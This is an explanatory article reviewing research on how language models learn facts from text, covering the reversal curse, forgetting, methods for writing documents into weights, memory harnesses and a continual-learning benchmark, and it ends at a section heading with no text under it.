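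In principle, one could work out the name from the forward direction. By Bayes' rule, P(name | title) is proportional to P(title | name) × P(name), so one could compute this product for every name, with *Abyssal Melodies* as the title, and pick the highest. A model predicting the next token does no such search. It starts from the vectors for *Abyssal Melodies*, and training on the forward sentence never rewarded it for predicting Hawthorne from them. Berglund and colleagues suggest this explanation only as a sketch.

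When the sentence is in the context, the model doesn't depend on that missing link. Attention can add Hawthorne's name to the vector for *Abyssal Melodies*. When the title then appears in the question, the model can match it to the first mention and retrieve the name.

Real facts seem to show the same asymmetry. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother or father 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it includes only parents that GPT-4 had already named. GPT-4's training may also have discouraged it from discussing private individuals, although older models without such training also showed the asymmetry. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions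 of training tokens, because many facts are rare. A rare fact may well appear in only one order.

People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the model's 96.7% accuracy forwards and 0.1% backwards.

The reversal curse comes partly from the training task. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, a next-token predictor, scored 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested two kinds of gap-filling training in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). Models trained on next-token prediction still scored close to 0% on reversals, while those trained to fill gaps scored between 16.7% and 100% on three of the datasets. When the researchers stopped hiding the name that the model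 would later have to produce, the gap-filling scores fell to 0%.

So gap-filling works by adding the missing term, but it doesn't seem to make the model treat "A is B" and "B is A" as one fact. The model's vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple probe often couldn't tell such a pair from two different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries, though they concede that their probe could have missed a more complicated link. By contrast, a technician who learns that cold reagent reacts slowly can answer "What makes reagent react slowly?" without a second lesson.

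### The same facts by two routes

Reversal is only one kind of inference. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared several in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either through fine-tuning or in its context. Their most elaborate dataset covers 110 categories of animals and objects. It copies the structure of real knowledge but replaces the words with nonsense, so that the model can't answer from pre-training. For example, gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals), and abmes are rony (warm-blooded).

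The researchers spread these facts over 2,200 short articles, then tested the model on reworded facts, reversals and two-step deductions such as "gruds are rony". In the hardest test, the only fact the articles gave about a category was the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest.

The model reversed nearly all of Berglund and colleagues' facts about celebrities when they were in its context, but almost none after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the question. On the nonsense categories, putting the facts in context also worked better overall, but by a smaller margin, and it barely helped on the hardest test. Fine-tuning even produced some correct reversals there, though a model can associate eagles with birds without reversing anything if the articles also mention that eagles have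 wings.

Models don't always learn better from text in their context than from fine-tuning on it. A smaller Gemini model made worse deductions from the context than after fine-tuning. In another test, models had to learn an invented procedure for transforming formulas. With few examples, they did better using the context than after fine-tuning, but adding examples hardly improved their results from context, while their results from fine-tuning kept improving. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, and none of the newer models that reason before answering, which could in principle search through candidate names.

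*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) connects these failures to an old experiment on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the food or water. They had learned something they had no use for at the time, which psychologists call latent learning.

To test for it in language models, the researchers trained small models on 4,096 codebooks, tables for turning one set of symbols into another. Some training documents printed a table, some used it to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left a few entries out of every encoding exercise. The trained models could recite the tables, and they could encode with the left-out entries if the table was in the context. Without the table in the context, they failed almost completely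 on messages made up of those entries. In the laboratory, such a model could recite the whole list of error codes but would be unable to interpret a code it had never seen used in training.

Lampinen and colleagues then put the relevant training document back into the context, among several irrelevant ones. The models did very well on both the codebooks and a reversal test, but only if some training documents had given them practice at using information from earlier in the same text. Without that practice, they scored about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks. In a maze, an artificial agent also got better at finding objects it had often passed but never had to look for, though it stayed far worse at this than at finding its usual targets. Because the researchers picked the right document each time, the experiment shows how much a good memory could help but doesn't show how a model could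 find the right memory.

Models can evidently draw some conclusions from training texts, but not reliably. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on separate statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When someone then addressed the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues think mere association could explain this result, and they note that such successes are usually infrequent.

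### How many times a model has to meet a fact

A person can learn a fact from one reading. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. They trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, whose wording never varied, the models could reproduce the text but struggled to answer questions such as where someone was born, even when they were larger or trained for longer.

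Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Probes suggested that this was because models trained on varied texts stored a person's birth city almost entirely in the vectors for the name. Models trained on a single text seemed to spread it over the other words of the biography, which are missing from a question that gives only the name. Including questions about some of the people in the first stage of training also worked, and gave 86.6% accuracy on questions about the rest. A laboratory that trained a model on its one manual would be repeating the single-text condition, which failed.

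Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, then measured how repetition affects how many bits of knowledge a model can store. Picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits, and all the randomly chosen facts about one person take about 47. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, in whatever wording, models stored about 2 bits per weight, enough for a model with 100 million weights to hold the facts about roughly four million people. After 100 exposures, models stored only half as much.

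Irrelevant text made this worse. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. These figures describe how much repetition it takes to fill a small network, not how much it takes to learn a single fact, which a network with room to spare could presumably do sooner.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, looked for the same effect in real text. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose training data is public, and searched the 97 million web documents in that data for answers to two standard sets of questions. About two-thirds of the questions in one set and 71% of those in the other had an answer in the data. When answering without access to the documents, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions with an answer in more than 50 documents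 as on those with an answer in one to five.

Repetition may not explain all of that increase. Facts that many websites mention tend to be about familiar subjects, and questions about them may be easier. Accuracy also rose with frequency when the models were given a passage containing the answer, although less steeply.

Even when the training data contained the answer, the best model got only 28.3% of one set of questions right, compared with 52.8% when it had about 200 words of the relevant document in its context. In the smallest models, frequency in the training data made no difference, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that small models lack the capacity to memorise. But those models could hardly answer questions at all, getting only about 2% right even with the passage in context. Current commercial models are far larger and surely remember more, but a specialist manual is likely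 to be among the rare documents.

### Why new learning damages old learning

Training for longer on the manual would help the model remember it, but every step changes weights that other knowledge depends on. Even a network with two weights, a and b, can show the problem. Suppose it predicts how many minutes reagent should stand before use. It predicts a + b for the laboratory's old analyser and a alone for a new one.

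The first task is to learn that the old analyser's reagent needs 30 minutes. Both weights start at 0 and affect the prediction equally, so training raises them together until a = 15 and b = 15. The second task is to learn that the new analyser's reagent needs 5 minutes. The network predicts 15, so training lowers a to 5 but doesn't change b, which doesn't affect this prediction. The network is now right about the new analyser, but it predicts 20 minutes for the old one instead of 30.

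Setting a = 5 and b = 25 would suit both tasks, and training on both tasks together would find those values. Training on the second task alone doesn't find them, because its penalty has no term for the old analyser.

This is catastrophic forgetting on a tiny scale. Language models are prone to it because they store many facts in overlapping sets of weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, calls the loss sudden and complete, and as inevitable in modern models as in the small networks where researchers first observed it over 35 years ago. "Complete" is too strong, since developers routinely fine-tune large models without wiping out what they learned in pre-training. The damage depends on how much the new material shares with the old and how long the training lasts. Mixing old texts with the new ones reduces it, as does training only a small set of added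 weights. But learning new facts still conflicts with keeping old ones, because a fact that takes many exposures to learn gives training many chances to overwrite something else.

### Two memories in the brain

People forget too, but learning to use a new machine doesn't usually make them forget how to use the old one. The theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and two colleagues proposed in 1995, attributes this to two parts of the brain that learn differently. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly. It uses sets of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new record mostly leaves the old ones intact. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays its records, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them, a process called consolidation.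 Replaying new experiences among older ones has the same advantage as training the two-weight network on both analysers together.

On this theory, the technician can remember the warning about cold reagent after one reading because her hippocampus stores it at once. Her neocortex then has weeks to fit it in with what she already knows about analysers.

McClelland also co-wrote *Latent learning*, which proposes a second benefit of the fast system. Recalling a whole episode lets someone use details that didn't matter when it happened, much as putting a document back into the context let the models use the neglected codebook entries. Damage to the hippocampus impaired latent learning in some animal experiments, but other studies suggest that some forms of it don't depend on that region.

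Pre-training resembles the slow system because small changes to shared weights build up general knowledge over many texts. Many researchers think models have no equivalent of the fast system, because nothing passes from the context into the weights. Transformer compares a chatbot that saves notes about its user to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on tattoos.

Others think the context and notes may be enough. Several papers compare attention with how the brain retrieves episodes, since both find a stored item by matching it to a cue. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The codebook experiment gives this view some support, because the models could use their old training documents flexibly when given them again. But a model that looks up a note a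 hundred times gets no better at the subject, whereas the technician's understanding of analysers improves with experience.

### A child's hundred million words

Since 2023, researchers have run a competition called BabyLM, in which entrants train language models on at most 100 million words. The organisers chose that limit because it is about as much language as a child meets by the age of 13. Many leading developers don't publish how much text they use to train their newest models, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it pre-trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as the child meets.

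Critics object that a model starts from random weights, while evolution shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so some of the child's learning happened before birth. This is partly right, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information and contains no vocabulary or facts about the world. Writing is also only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to prepare people for reading. Evolution may well have given people a better way of learning, which would help explain the gap between people and models, but the gap would still be real.

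Children also learn from much more than words. A child who hears "cup" can see one, hold it and drop it, and adults respond to what she says. A word count includes none of this. But children blind from birth learn to talk on a broadly similar schedule, so sight, at least, can't account for most of the difference.

A stronger objection is that models learn far more than a 13-year-old does, including dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of medicine and law. BabyLM's results support this objection. The winning models in the first competition trained on at most 100 million words, repeated many times, and beat models trained on trillions of words on the competition's language tests. Learning English grammar evidently takes far less text than learning everything else a large model knows.

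The ratio of 270,000 is therefore poor evidence of how much better people learn from a page. Comparing fine-tuning a model on facts with putting them in its context avoids all three objections, because the model is the same. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same starting weights, lack of a body and general knowledge in both cases, but it could reverse the facts about the celebrities only when they were in its context.

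## Which methods write what was read into the weights, and how well do they work?

Models learn facts much better from several wordings than from one. When only one text is available, such as a single manual, the most common remedy is to have a language model write a lot of new text about it and train on that as well. Researchers have also built networks that turn a document directly into changes to a model's weights, models whose parts learn at different speeds, and small models that serve as the memory of a larger one.

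Nearly all the experiments test recall, meaning whether the model can answer questions that the text answers directly. Fewer test whether the model can draw conclusions from the text, remember it after learning other texts, and do everything else as well as before.

### Having a model write its own study material

EntiGraph, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model list the people, things and concepts in a document and write about how they relate. From the technician's manual, it might produce a passage on how refrigeration, reagent and calibration are connected. That passage would put the warning on page 80 next to the procedure on page 30, which the manual never does. The model being taught then continues its pre-training on these texts.

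*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) reports that EntiGraph did worse than training on generated questions and answers, although it generalised better. In the paper's own method, Active Reading, the model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as putting its events on a timeline, rephrasing it or writing a quiz. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the results become training text. In a second version, the prompt also describes the coming test, and the model starts by imagining questions that might be on it.

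Lin and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. One set of documents was the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure questions, and the other was companies' financial reports. Each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words. These are the percentages of right answers, without the documents in context except in the last row:

| What the model trained on | Wikipedia | Finance: finding information | Finance: all questions |
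|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, told about the test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| Nothing new, but document in context | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading did as well as giving the same model the right article in context. That standard is lower than it sounds, because a larger Llama model scored 90.6% with the articles in context. Llama's pre-training data also included Wikipedia, so some of the gain may come from making half-learned facts easier to retrieve. On the questions in the last column, which include some that require calculation or logical reasoning, the trained model scored far below the one that had the document, so Active Reading evidently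 improves recall more than inference.

It also takes a lot of text. The articles numbered about 6,000 (0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million), so 4 billion words of study material comes to more than 600,000 words per article, or about eight times the length of the technician's manual.

When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other articles to the training, the model's recall of the original articles fell substantially. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold helped the model learn new facts but damaged its older skills, so they mixed in much more ordinary pre-training text to repair the damage. To their surprise, this also restored recall of the original articles, although the number of training steps on those articles stayed the same. They then generated a trillion tokens about the whole of Wikipedia, and the resulting 8-billion-weight model beat the 405-billion-weight version of Llama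 3.1 on factual questions. This is by far the largest amount of material in any of these experiments, but the model learned it in one long training run, not article by article.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, went a step further and trained a model to write better study material. Their method, SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative sets of notes, mostly lists of what the passage implies.
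2. For each set, a copy of the model trains on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on writing the notes that produced the best copy, and the process repeats with new passages.

The passages and questions came from SQuAD. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages themselves, and 47.0% after training on SEAL's notes. SEAL's notes also worked better than notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, so apparently the notes that look like good summaries aren't always the ones that best help a model learn. The model still got more than half of the questions wrong, though the passages were only a few sentences long. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one update after another, the model got worse at questions about the earlier passages. Training the method also takes a lot of compute, because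 every candidate set of notes needs its own round of fine-tuning.

### Learning only what is new

SEAL has no way of deciding whether a passage is worth learning. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) is designed to make a model study only what is new to it and believable. It measures novelty by averaging the pre-training penalty, −log p, over the tokens of a passage. Choi tested this measure on 60 science passages: 20 about familiar facts, 20 about discoveries too recent for the model to know, and 20 about plausible falsehoods. The familiar passages averaged 1.25, or a probability of about 29% per token. The discoveries and the falsehoods both averaged about 2.2, or 11% per token.

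A threshold of 1.65 therefore flagged all unfamiliar passages but couldn't separate discoveries from falsehoods. To tell them apart, the model wrote questions and answers about each unfamiliar passage, such as whether a given protein could bind to a given receptor, and checked the answers against its existing knowledge. It then trained on the pairs that passed, up to the point where the passage failed a serious check.

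The check hardly distinguished true passages from false ones. Of the true passages, 14 out of 20 passed every question, compared with 13 out of 19 false ones, and every false passage contributed something to the training. Choi calls this a structural blind spot of a model that verifies its own reading. Such a model can't tell a new truth from a falsehood that fits everything it knows.

Choi reports that the model's chance of correctly answering one question, about graphene, rose from 6% to 54%. The average over all 21 questions about new findings rose only from 26.9% to 31.1%, compared with 29.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the passages. The model did significantly better on five questions and significantly worse on three, so some forgetting occurs even after a few dozen passages.

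The better argument for training on questions and answers is that what the model learns depends less on the passage's wording. Choi compared how well the model predicted each passage with how well it predicted a paraphrase. After one light round of question-and-answer training, the model's advantage on the original wording shrank slightly. This didn't clearly happen with ordinary fine-tuning. The pattern held for four models, the largest with 32 billion weights. But the gains on the 21 questions come from three rounds of training, and by then the model favoured the original wording more than before.

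### Adapters for a set of documents

Choi's method and SEAL both leave the model's own weights alone and train a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. Where the model has a table of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + α · B · A

Here α is a scaling number, B is a tall, narrow table, and A is a short, wide one. The width of B is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has almost 17 million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

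In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) used adapters to store small document collections in a version of Google's Gemma 4. A stronger model extracted claims from the documents and wrote eight training questions and two test questions about each. On 15 documents, the adapted model answered 84.2% of the test questions correctly without seeing any of their text. Without the adapter, Gemma scored 58.9% when a keyword search supplied five passages and 65.6% when it was always given the right passage.

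Figuerola Hurtado acknowledges that the comparison favours the adapter. The scoring program checks for a short expected answer, and training had taught the adapted model to answer in that style, while the original model tends to paraphrase. Training also included eight versions of every test question. The result shows that an adapter can store facts it was repeatedly trained on, but not that the adapted model could trace high glucose results to cold reagent without training on a question about that. Figuerola Hurtado ran each configuration only once and didn't test how the training affected the model's existing skills.

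The most useful finding is that shortening the answers to the training questions to a few words and dropping trivia raised overall accuracy on the 15 documents from 57.7% to 85.7%. Adding texts in the style of EntiGraph brought no improvement. An adapter's capacity is also limited. With rank 64, recall was 71% for 25 documents but only 50% for 50 documents, and doubling the rank raised the latter to 64%. For the largest collection, 99 documents, recall reached 68.4% with rank 256 and rewritten answers. That adapter takes up 1.65 gigabytes, which is a lot of space for partial recall of 99 documents.

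### From document to weights in one pass

Training an adapter on even one document takes minutes or hours. Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, produces one in a fraction of a second. It builds on a slower technique called context distillation, in which a model learns to answer without a document as it would have answered with it. For a question x, a document c and an answer y, training adjusts the weights until

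P(y | x), with the new weights ≈ P(y | x, c), with the old weights

For each document, this method needs many questions and a separate training run. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a second network to predict the result of that training. The target model processes the document once. The second network, which has 309 million weights, takes the vectors from each of that model's layers and outputs the numbers for A and B. The target model then uses this adapter to answer questions without the document. For a long document, the second network makes an adapter for each part and combines them, so the adapter's rank grows with the document's length.

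The researchers compared the methods on 100 examples from SQuAD. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it does with the passage in its context:

| Method | Score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 8.8 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 seconds |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 seconds |

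The first row is an upper bound, not a practical alternative, because nobody knows in advance what the technician will ask. Doc-to-LoRA was faster and more accurate than distillation on generated questions. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation would outperform it with hundreds or thousands of questions per passage, but take much longer. The 0.09 seconds excludes training the second network, which took millions of example texts, though a developer has to do that only once.

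Doc-to-LoRA kept more of full-context performance on some types of question than on others. It kept a little over 80% on the larger SQuAD test, where the answer appears in the passage. It kept only about 66% on DROP, where answers often involve counting or arithmetic, but 91% on ROPES, which asks the model to apply background knowledge to a new situation. It also worked on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, although its training texts had at most 2,344. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, less than half the length of the technician's manual, and then declined.

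Gemma 2, the target model in these tests, has only 2 billion weights, so its "full-context performance" is that of a rather weak reader. In the main tests, each question was also about the material its adapter came from, and Charakorn and colleagues suspect that their network has learned to rely on this. A technician uses dozens of manuals, and a model with an adapter for each would have to select the right ones to load, or combine them without mixing up the machines they describe.

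### Fast parts, slow parts and sleep

A model's context changes with every token, while its weights stay fixed. Nested Learning, a framework that Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced in 2025, adds update rates between these two. Hope, a model design based on it, passes information through a chain of blocks that update their weights at different intervals, for example every thousand steps for one block and every ten thousand for the next. The faster blocks learn recent material and the slower ones retain lasting information, much like the hippocampus and neocortex in complementary learning systems theory.

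Fast blocks still have to overwrite old material to make room for new. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, therefore added periods in which the model takes in nothing new and moves its recent learning into slower blocks:

1. The program works out the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and freezes everything else. It trains the new weights so that the model will behave after the update as it did before.
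3. It applies the update and clears the additions that earlier sleeps had made to the fast block, which frees up room there.
4. In a phase called dreaming, the model writes training texts about recent material and learns from the most promising ones, as in SEAL.

Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test on SQuAD, with one passage at a time and with 200 passages together. These are the percentages of right answers without the passages:

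| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from dreaming, the part that builds on SEAL. Moving knowledge between blocks added only a few points on its own. In the test with 200 passages, the model trained on all of them in one run, so the test does not measure learning in sequence.

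A better test of retention used two languages that the models hadn't learned in pre-training, Kalamang and Manchu. The models studied one after the other, then translated from both into English. With ordinary in-context learning, performance dropped sharply compared with studying each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning led to severe forgetting of at least one language, while the version of Hope with three stages of consolidation kept almost all of its ability in both. Hope also did best when it had to learn new categories of text in instalments. In October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method as a way for models to absorb new facts continuously while reducing catastrophic forgetting. The experiments support the claim about forgetting on a small scale. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and the language test covered only two languages, so the results provide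 little evidence of how much a model would retain after many more rounds of learning.

A different method, also called sleep, doesn't change the weights. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), the model pauses at regular intervals and processes the latest stretch of text again, which refines the keys and values that attention will later use for that stretch. On unfamiliar computer code, a model that went over each stretch twice in total predicted the next token as well as an ordinary model with 2.1 times as much context. With four passes, the factor was 2.39. The largest model had 1.2 billion weights. This kind of sleep helps a model get more out of the manual while it is in the context, but the improvement is lost once the manual is no longer there.

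### A second model as the memory

Another way to protect a model from forgetting is to leave its weights unchanged and train a separate model. In MeMo ("Memory as a Model"), a small memory model learns the documents and a larger executive model queries it. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight memory model on questions and answers that another model had written. Some of these combine facts from different documents. Others give a description of a person or thing as the question and its name as the answer, to counter the reversal curse.

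The executive model breaks a user's question into simpler ones and sends them to the memory model. The executive model then uses the replies to identify the person or thing the question is about, requests further facts and writes the answer. It is never given the documents, and it can be a commercial model whose weights are not public, because the two models exchange ordinary text.

These are the percentages of right answers with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the executive model:

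| Source of information | BrowseComp-Plus | NarrativeQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 27.0 | 14.3 | 23.2 |
| Best other search method | 66.3 | 26.6 | 57.0 |
| MeMo | 66.7 | 53.6 | 60.2 |
| The right documents in context | 88.3 | 60.4 | 73.0 |

All three tests require some inference, because the answers depend on several documents or on a long story. MeMo's clearest success was on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts. A search that returns only a few passages is poorly suited to such questions. MeMo could also ask follow-up questions, while the search methods retrieved a fixed number of passages, so part of its advantage may come from asking repeatedly rather than from storing the text in weights. Giving Gemini the right documents still worked better than MeMo on every test.

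The memory model can forget what it has learned, but the executive model can't, because its weights don't change. Quek and colleagues split the NarrativeQA material in half, trained a memory model on each half and merged the two by combining their changes in weights. This took a third less computation than retraining on everything when the second half arrived, but it lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini as the executive model, and from 26.9% to 15.8% with a weaker one. These were the best results among 14 ways of merging, and they came after a single update. The NarrativeQA material consisted of only ten books and scripts, from which the researchers generated about 1.3 million question-and-answer pairs.

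### Why released models still have fixed weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, but each run produces another fixed version. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor said that it was training its code-completion model on whether users accepted the suggestions and releasing new versions throughout the day. The company is still retraining a specialised model on user feedback, however, and the model does not learn from what it reads.

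Forgetting is the most obvious obstacle. A released model might have to absorb thousands of documents one after another, and no experiment described here comes close to that. The large collections, such as Wikipedia or the 99 documents, went into the weights together. When new material was added later, as in SEAL's successive updates and MeMo's second half, the results got noticeably worse. Google's sleep method held up better, but with only two languages. The largest model these researchers trained had 32 billion weights. Larger models might forget less because they have more room, but these results don't show whether they would.

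Writing even a single document into the weights can take a lot of computation. Putting the technician's manual in a model's context requires no training, while Active Reading and MeMo generate study material many times the document's length before training begins. Doc-to-LoRA avoids most of this work. But a provider can normally serve all its users with one set of weights and process many requests together. If each user's model learned different things, the provider would have to store and load a separate adapter for each user, and the adapters would have to grow as users added documents.

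Sharing one set of learned weights among all users would be cheaper but would create a privacy problem. A model trained on one hospital's internal records might reveal them to another hospital. The provider could delete the records from its files, but the only dependable way to remove them from the model's weights is to retrain it without them. Users could also teach the model falsehoods, by accident or on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages or tricked it into posting them. Autolearn's check let through false passages almost as often as true ones, which suggests that a model can't yet be relied on to filter its own reading.

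The tests that a developer runs before release would also become outdated if the model kept learning. Laboratories check new models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and further training can change both. Quek and colleagues mention the loss of safety training as a known risk of fine-tuning, alongside the loss of knowledge and skills. A developer could repeat the tests after a monthly update, but could hardly do so after every document that every user supplies. Removing an adapter restores the tested model, but while the adapter is in use, the technician is getting answers from a somewhat different model.

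## Do notes, search and stored memories make up for fixed weights?

A laboratory that can't write its manuals into a model's weights can still keep them in files, along with a record of everything the model has done. The harness can then put the useful parts into the model's context. This lets the model look things up, but it's harder to establish whether it also makes the model better at its work over the weeks, as experience does for the technician.

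### What gets lost between storing and using

Suppose a model helped the technician in March trace high glucose results to a calibration with cold reagent. In May the potassium results are high for the same reason, and she asks again. What the model still has from March depends on how the harness stored that conversation.

The simplest method is to keep the full history in the context. This loses nothing until the context is full, but by May the March conversation is among two months of others, and models tend to become less accurate as irrelevant text accumulates. Processing the whole history again for new requests also costs money, though providers can reuse some of the computation.

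Retrieval puts only the passages that look relevant back into the context. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a test for coding agents, describes a program that follows the usual steps. The program stores a short account of each task, including the solution and whether it worked, and converts the account to a vector. When a new task arrives, the program converts its description in the same way, finds the closest stored vectors and places those accounts at the start of the context, up to a token limit. But a question about potassium will be closest to earlier questions about potassium, so the search may pass over the glucose conversation even though the cause is the same. Such misses can hurt performance. In MeMo's tests, even the best search method did much worse than putting the right documents in the context.

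A model can also write notes for itself, which the harness shows it at every later step. But when it writes a note, it has to judge what will matter later. A note such as "High glucose: recalibrate" records the fix but leaves out the refrigerator, so it won't stop a colleague from recalibrating with cold reagent. A model that notes only what seems useful at the time would forget where the food was, which the rats in the latent learning experiment remembered.

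Other systems extract memories automatically. Mem0 extracts short statements from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones for the next. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task. Extraction can lose the context a statement depends on. For example, "Reagent must stand for half an hour" is dangerous advice if the memory omits the name of the analyser it applies to.

Finally, a harness can summarise a history that grows too long, as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex do. If it later summarises the summary, it can't recover details the first summary left out unless the original is still stored. Even so, summarising works fairly well. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of fitting long tasks into 32,000 tokens. Codex-style summarising was the best existing method on two coding tests. It matched the paper's own method on one and scored 67.0%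 against 73.7% on the other.

### A test with something to learn

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent, meaning a model together with its harness, gains from experience. It couldn't just use a series of questions from existing tests. Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that solving one problem from a mathematics competition doesn't necessarily help with the next, so an agent that failed to improve might have had nothing to learn.

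Their tasks therefore have to meet three conditions. The agent must start well below the maximum score, the problems within a task must share some structure that the agent can't know from its training, and working on each problem must reveal something about that structure. There are six tasks, with 301 problems in all:

| Task | Problems | Hidden structure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | 13 channels, which can be silent for long periods | Overlap between reported and actual channels |
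| Bug fixing | 19 bugs in two software projects | Layout of the code and how to test it | Fixing the bug in few steps |
| Patient studies | 20 sets of data on an invented disease | Traits that predict survival in all five studies | Better estimates than the study's average |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, formats and quirks | Right answers with few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | Fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit |
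| Sales forecasts | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of price | Small errors |

The database contains Amazon product reviews, and the researchers deliberately made it confusing. The reviews of electronics are in a table called "g2_reviews", a column called "vrf" shows whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns

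1 − (queries used ÷ 15)

One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that already knows which table and column to use needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent starting from scratch might need three and score 0.80.

After question 20, a migration changes the database. It renames one table, so some old queries may fail. It also adds a column with updated prices for electronics but leaves the old column in place, so an old query for those prices still runs and returns an outdated price without an error. To do well, an agent has to notice which of its old facts are out of date and keep the rest.

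Two of the researchers reviewed every task. Two or three experts in the field then judged whether each task was realistic, whether early discoveries would help later and whether performance should measurably improve. Each expert spent about two hours per round of review. Their approval is weaker evidence than a human score would be, because they judged the tasks learnable but did not have to learn them themselves. Snorkel AI, the company that hosts the benchmark, is working on human scores for some tasks.

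### Measuring the gain

A strong model can score well on all of this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before every problem. For each problem,

gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the room the system had for improvement:

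normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average without) ÷ (maximum reward − average without)

In an invented example, two systems attempt a task with a maximum reward of 1. System A scores 0.70 with or without experience, so its gain is 0. System B scores 0.30 without experience and 0.50 with it, so its gain is 0.20. Its normalised gain is 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 29%.

System A is still the better choice for anyone who needs the work done today, so the benchmark also reports a normalised reward. The formula is the same as for gain, but the baseline for every system is GPT-5.4's score without experience. If that score were 0.40, system A's reward would be 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 50% and system B's would be 0.10 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 17%, even though B has the higher gain.

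### The full history beats most memory systems

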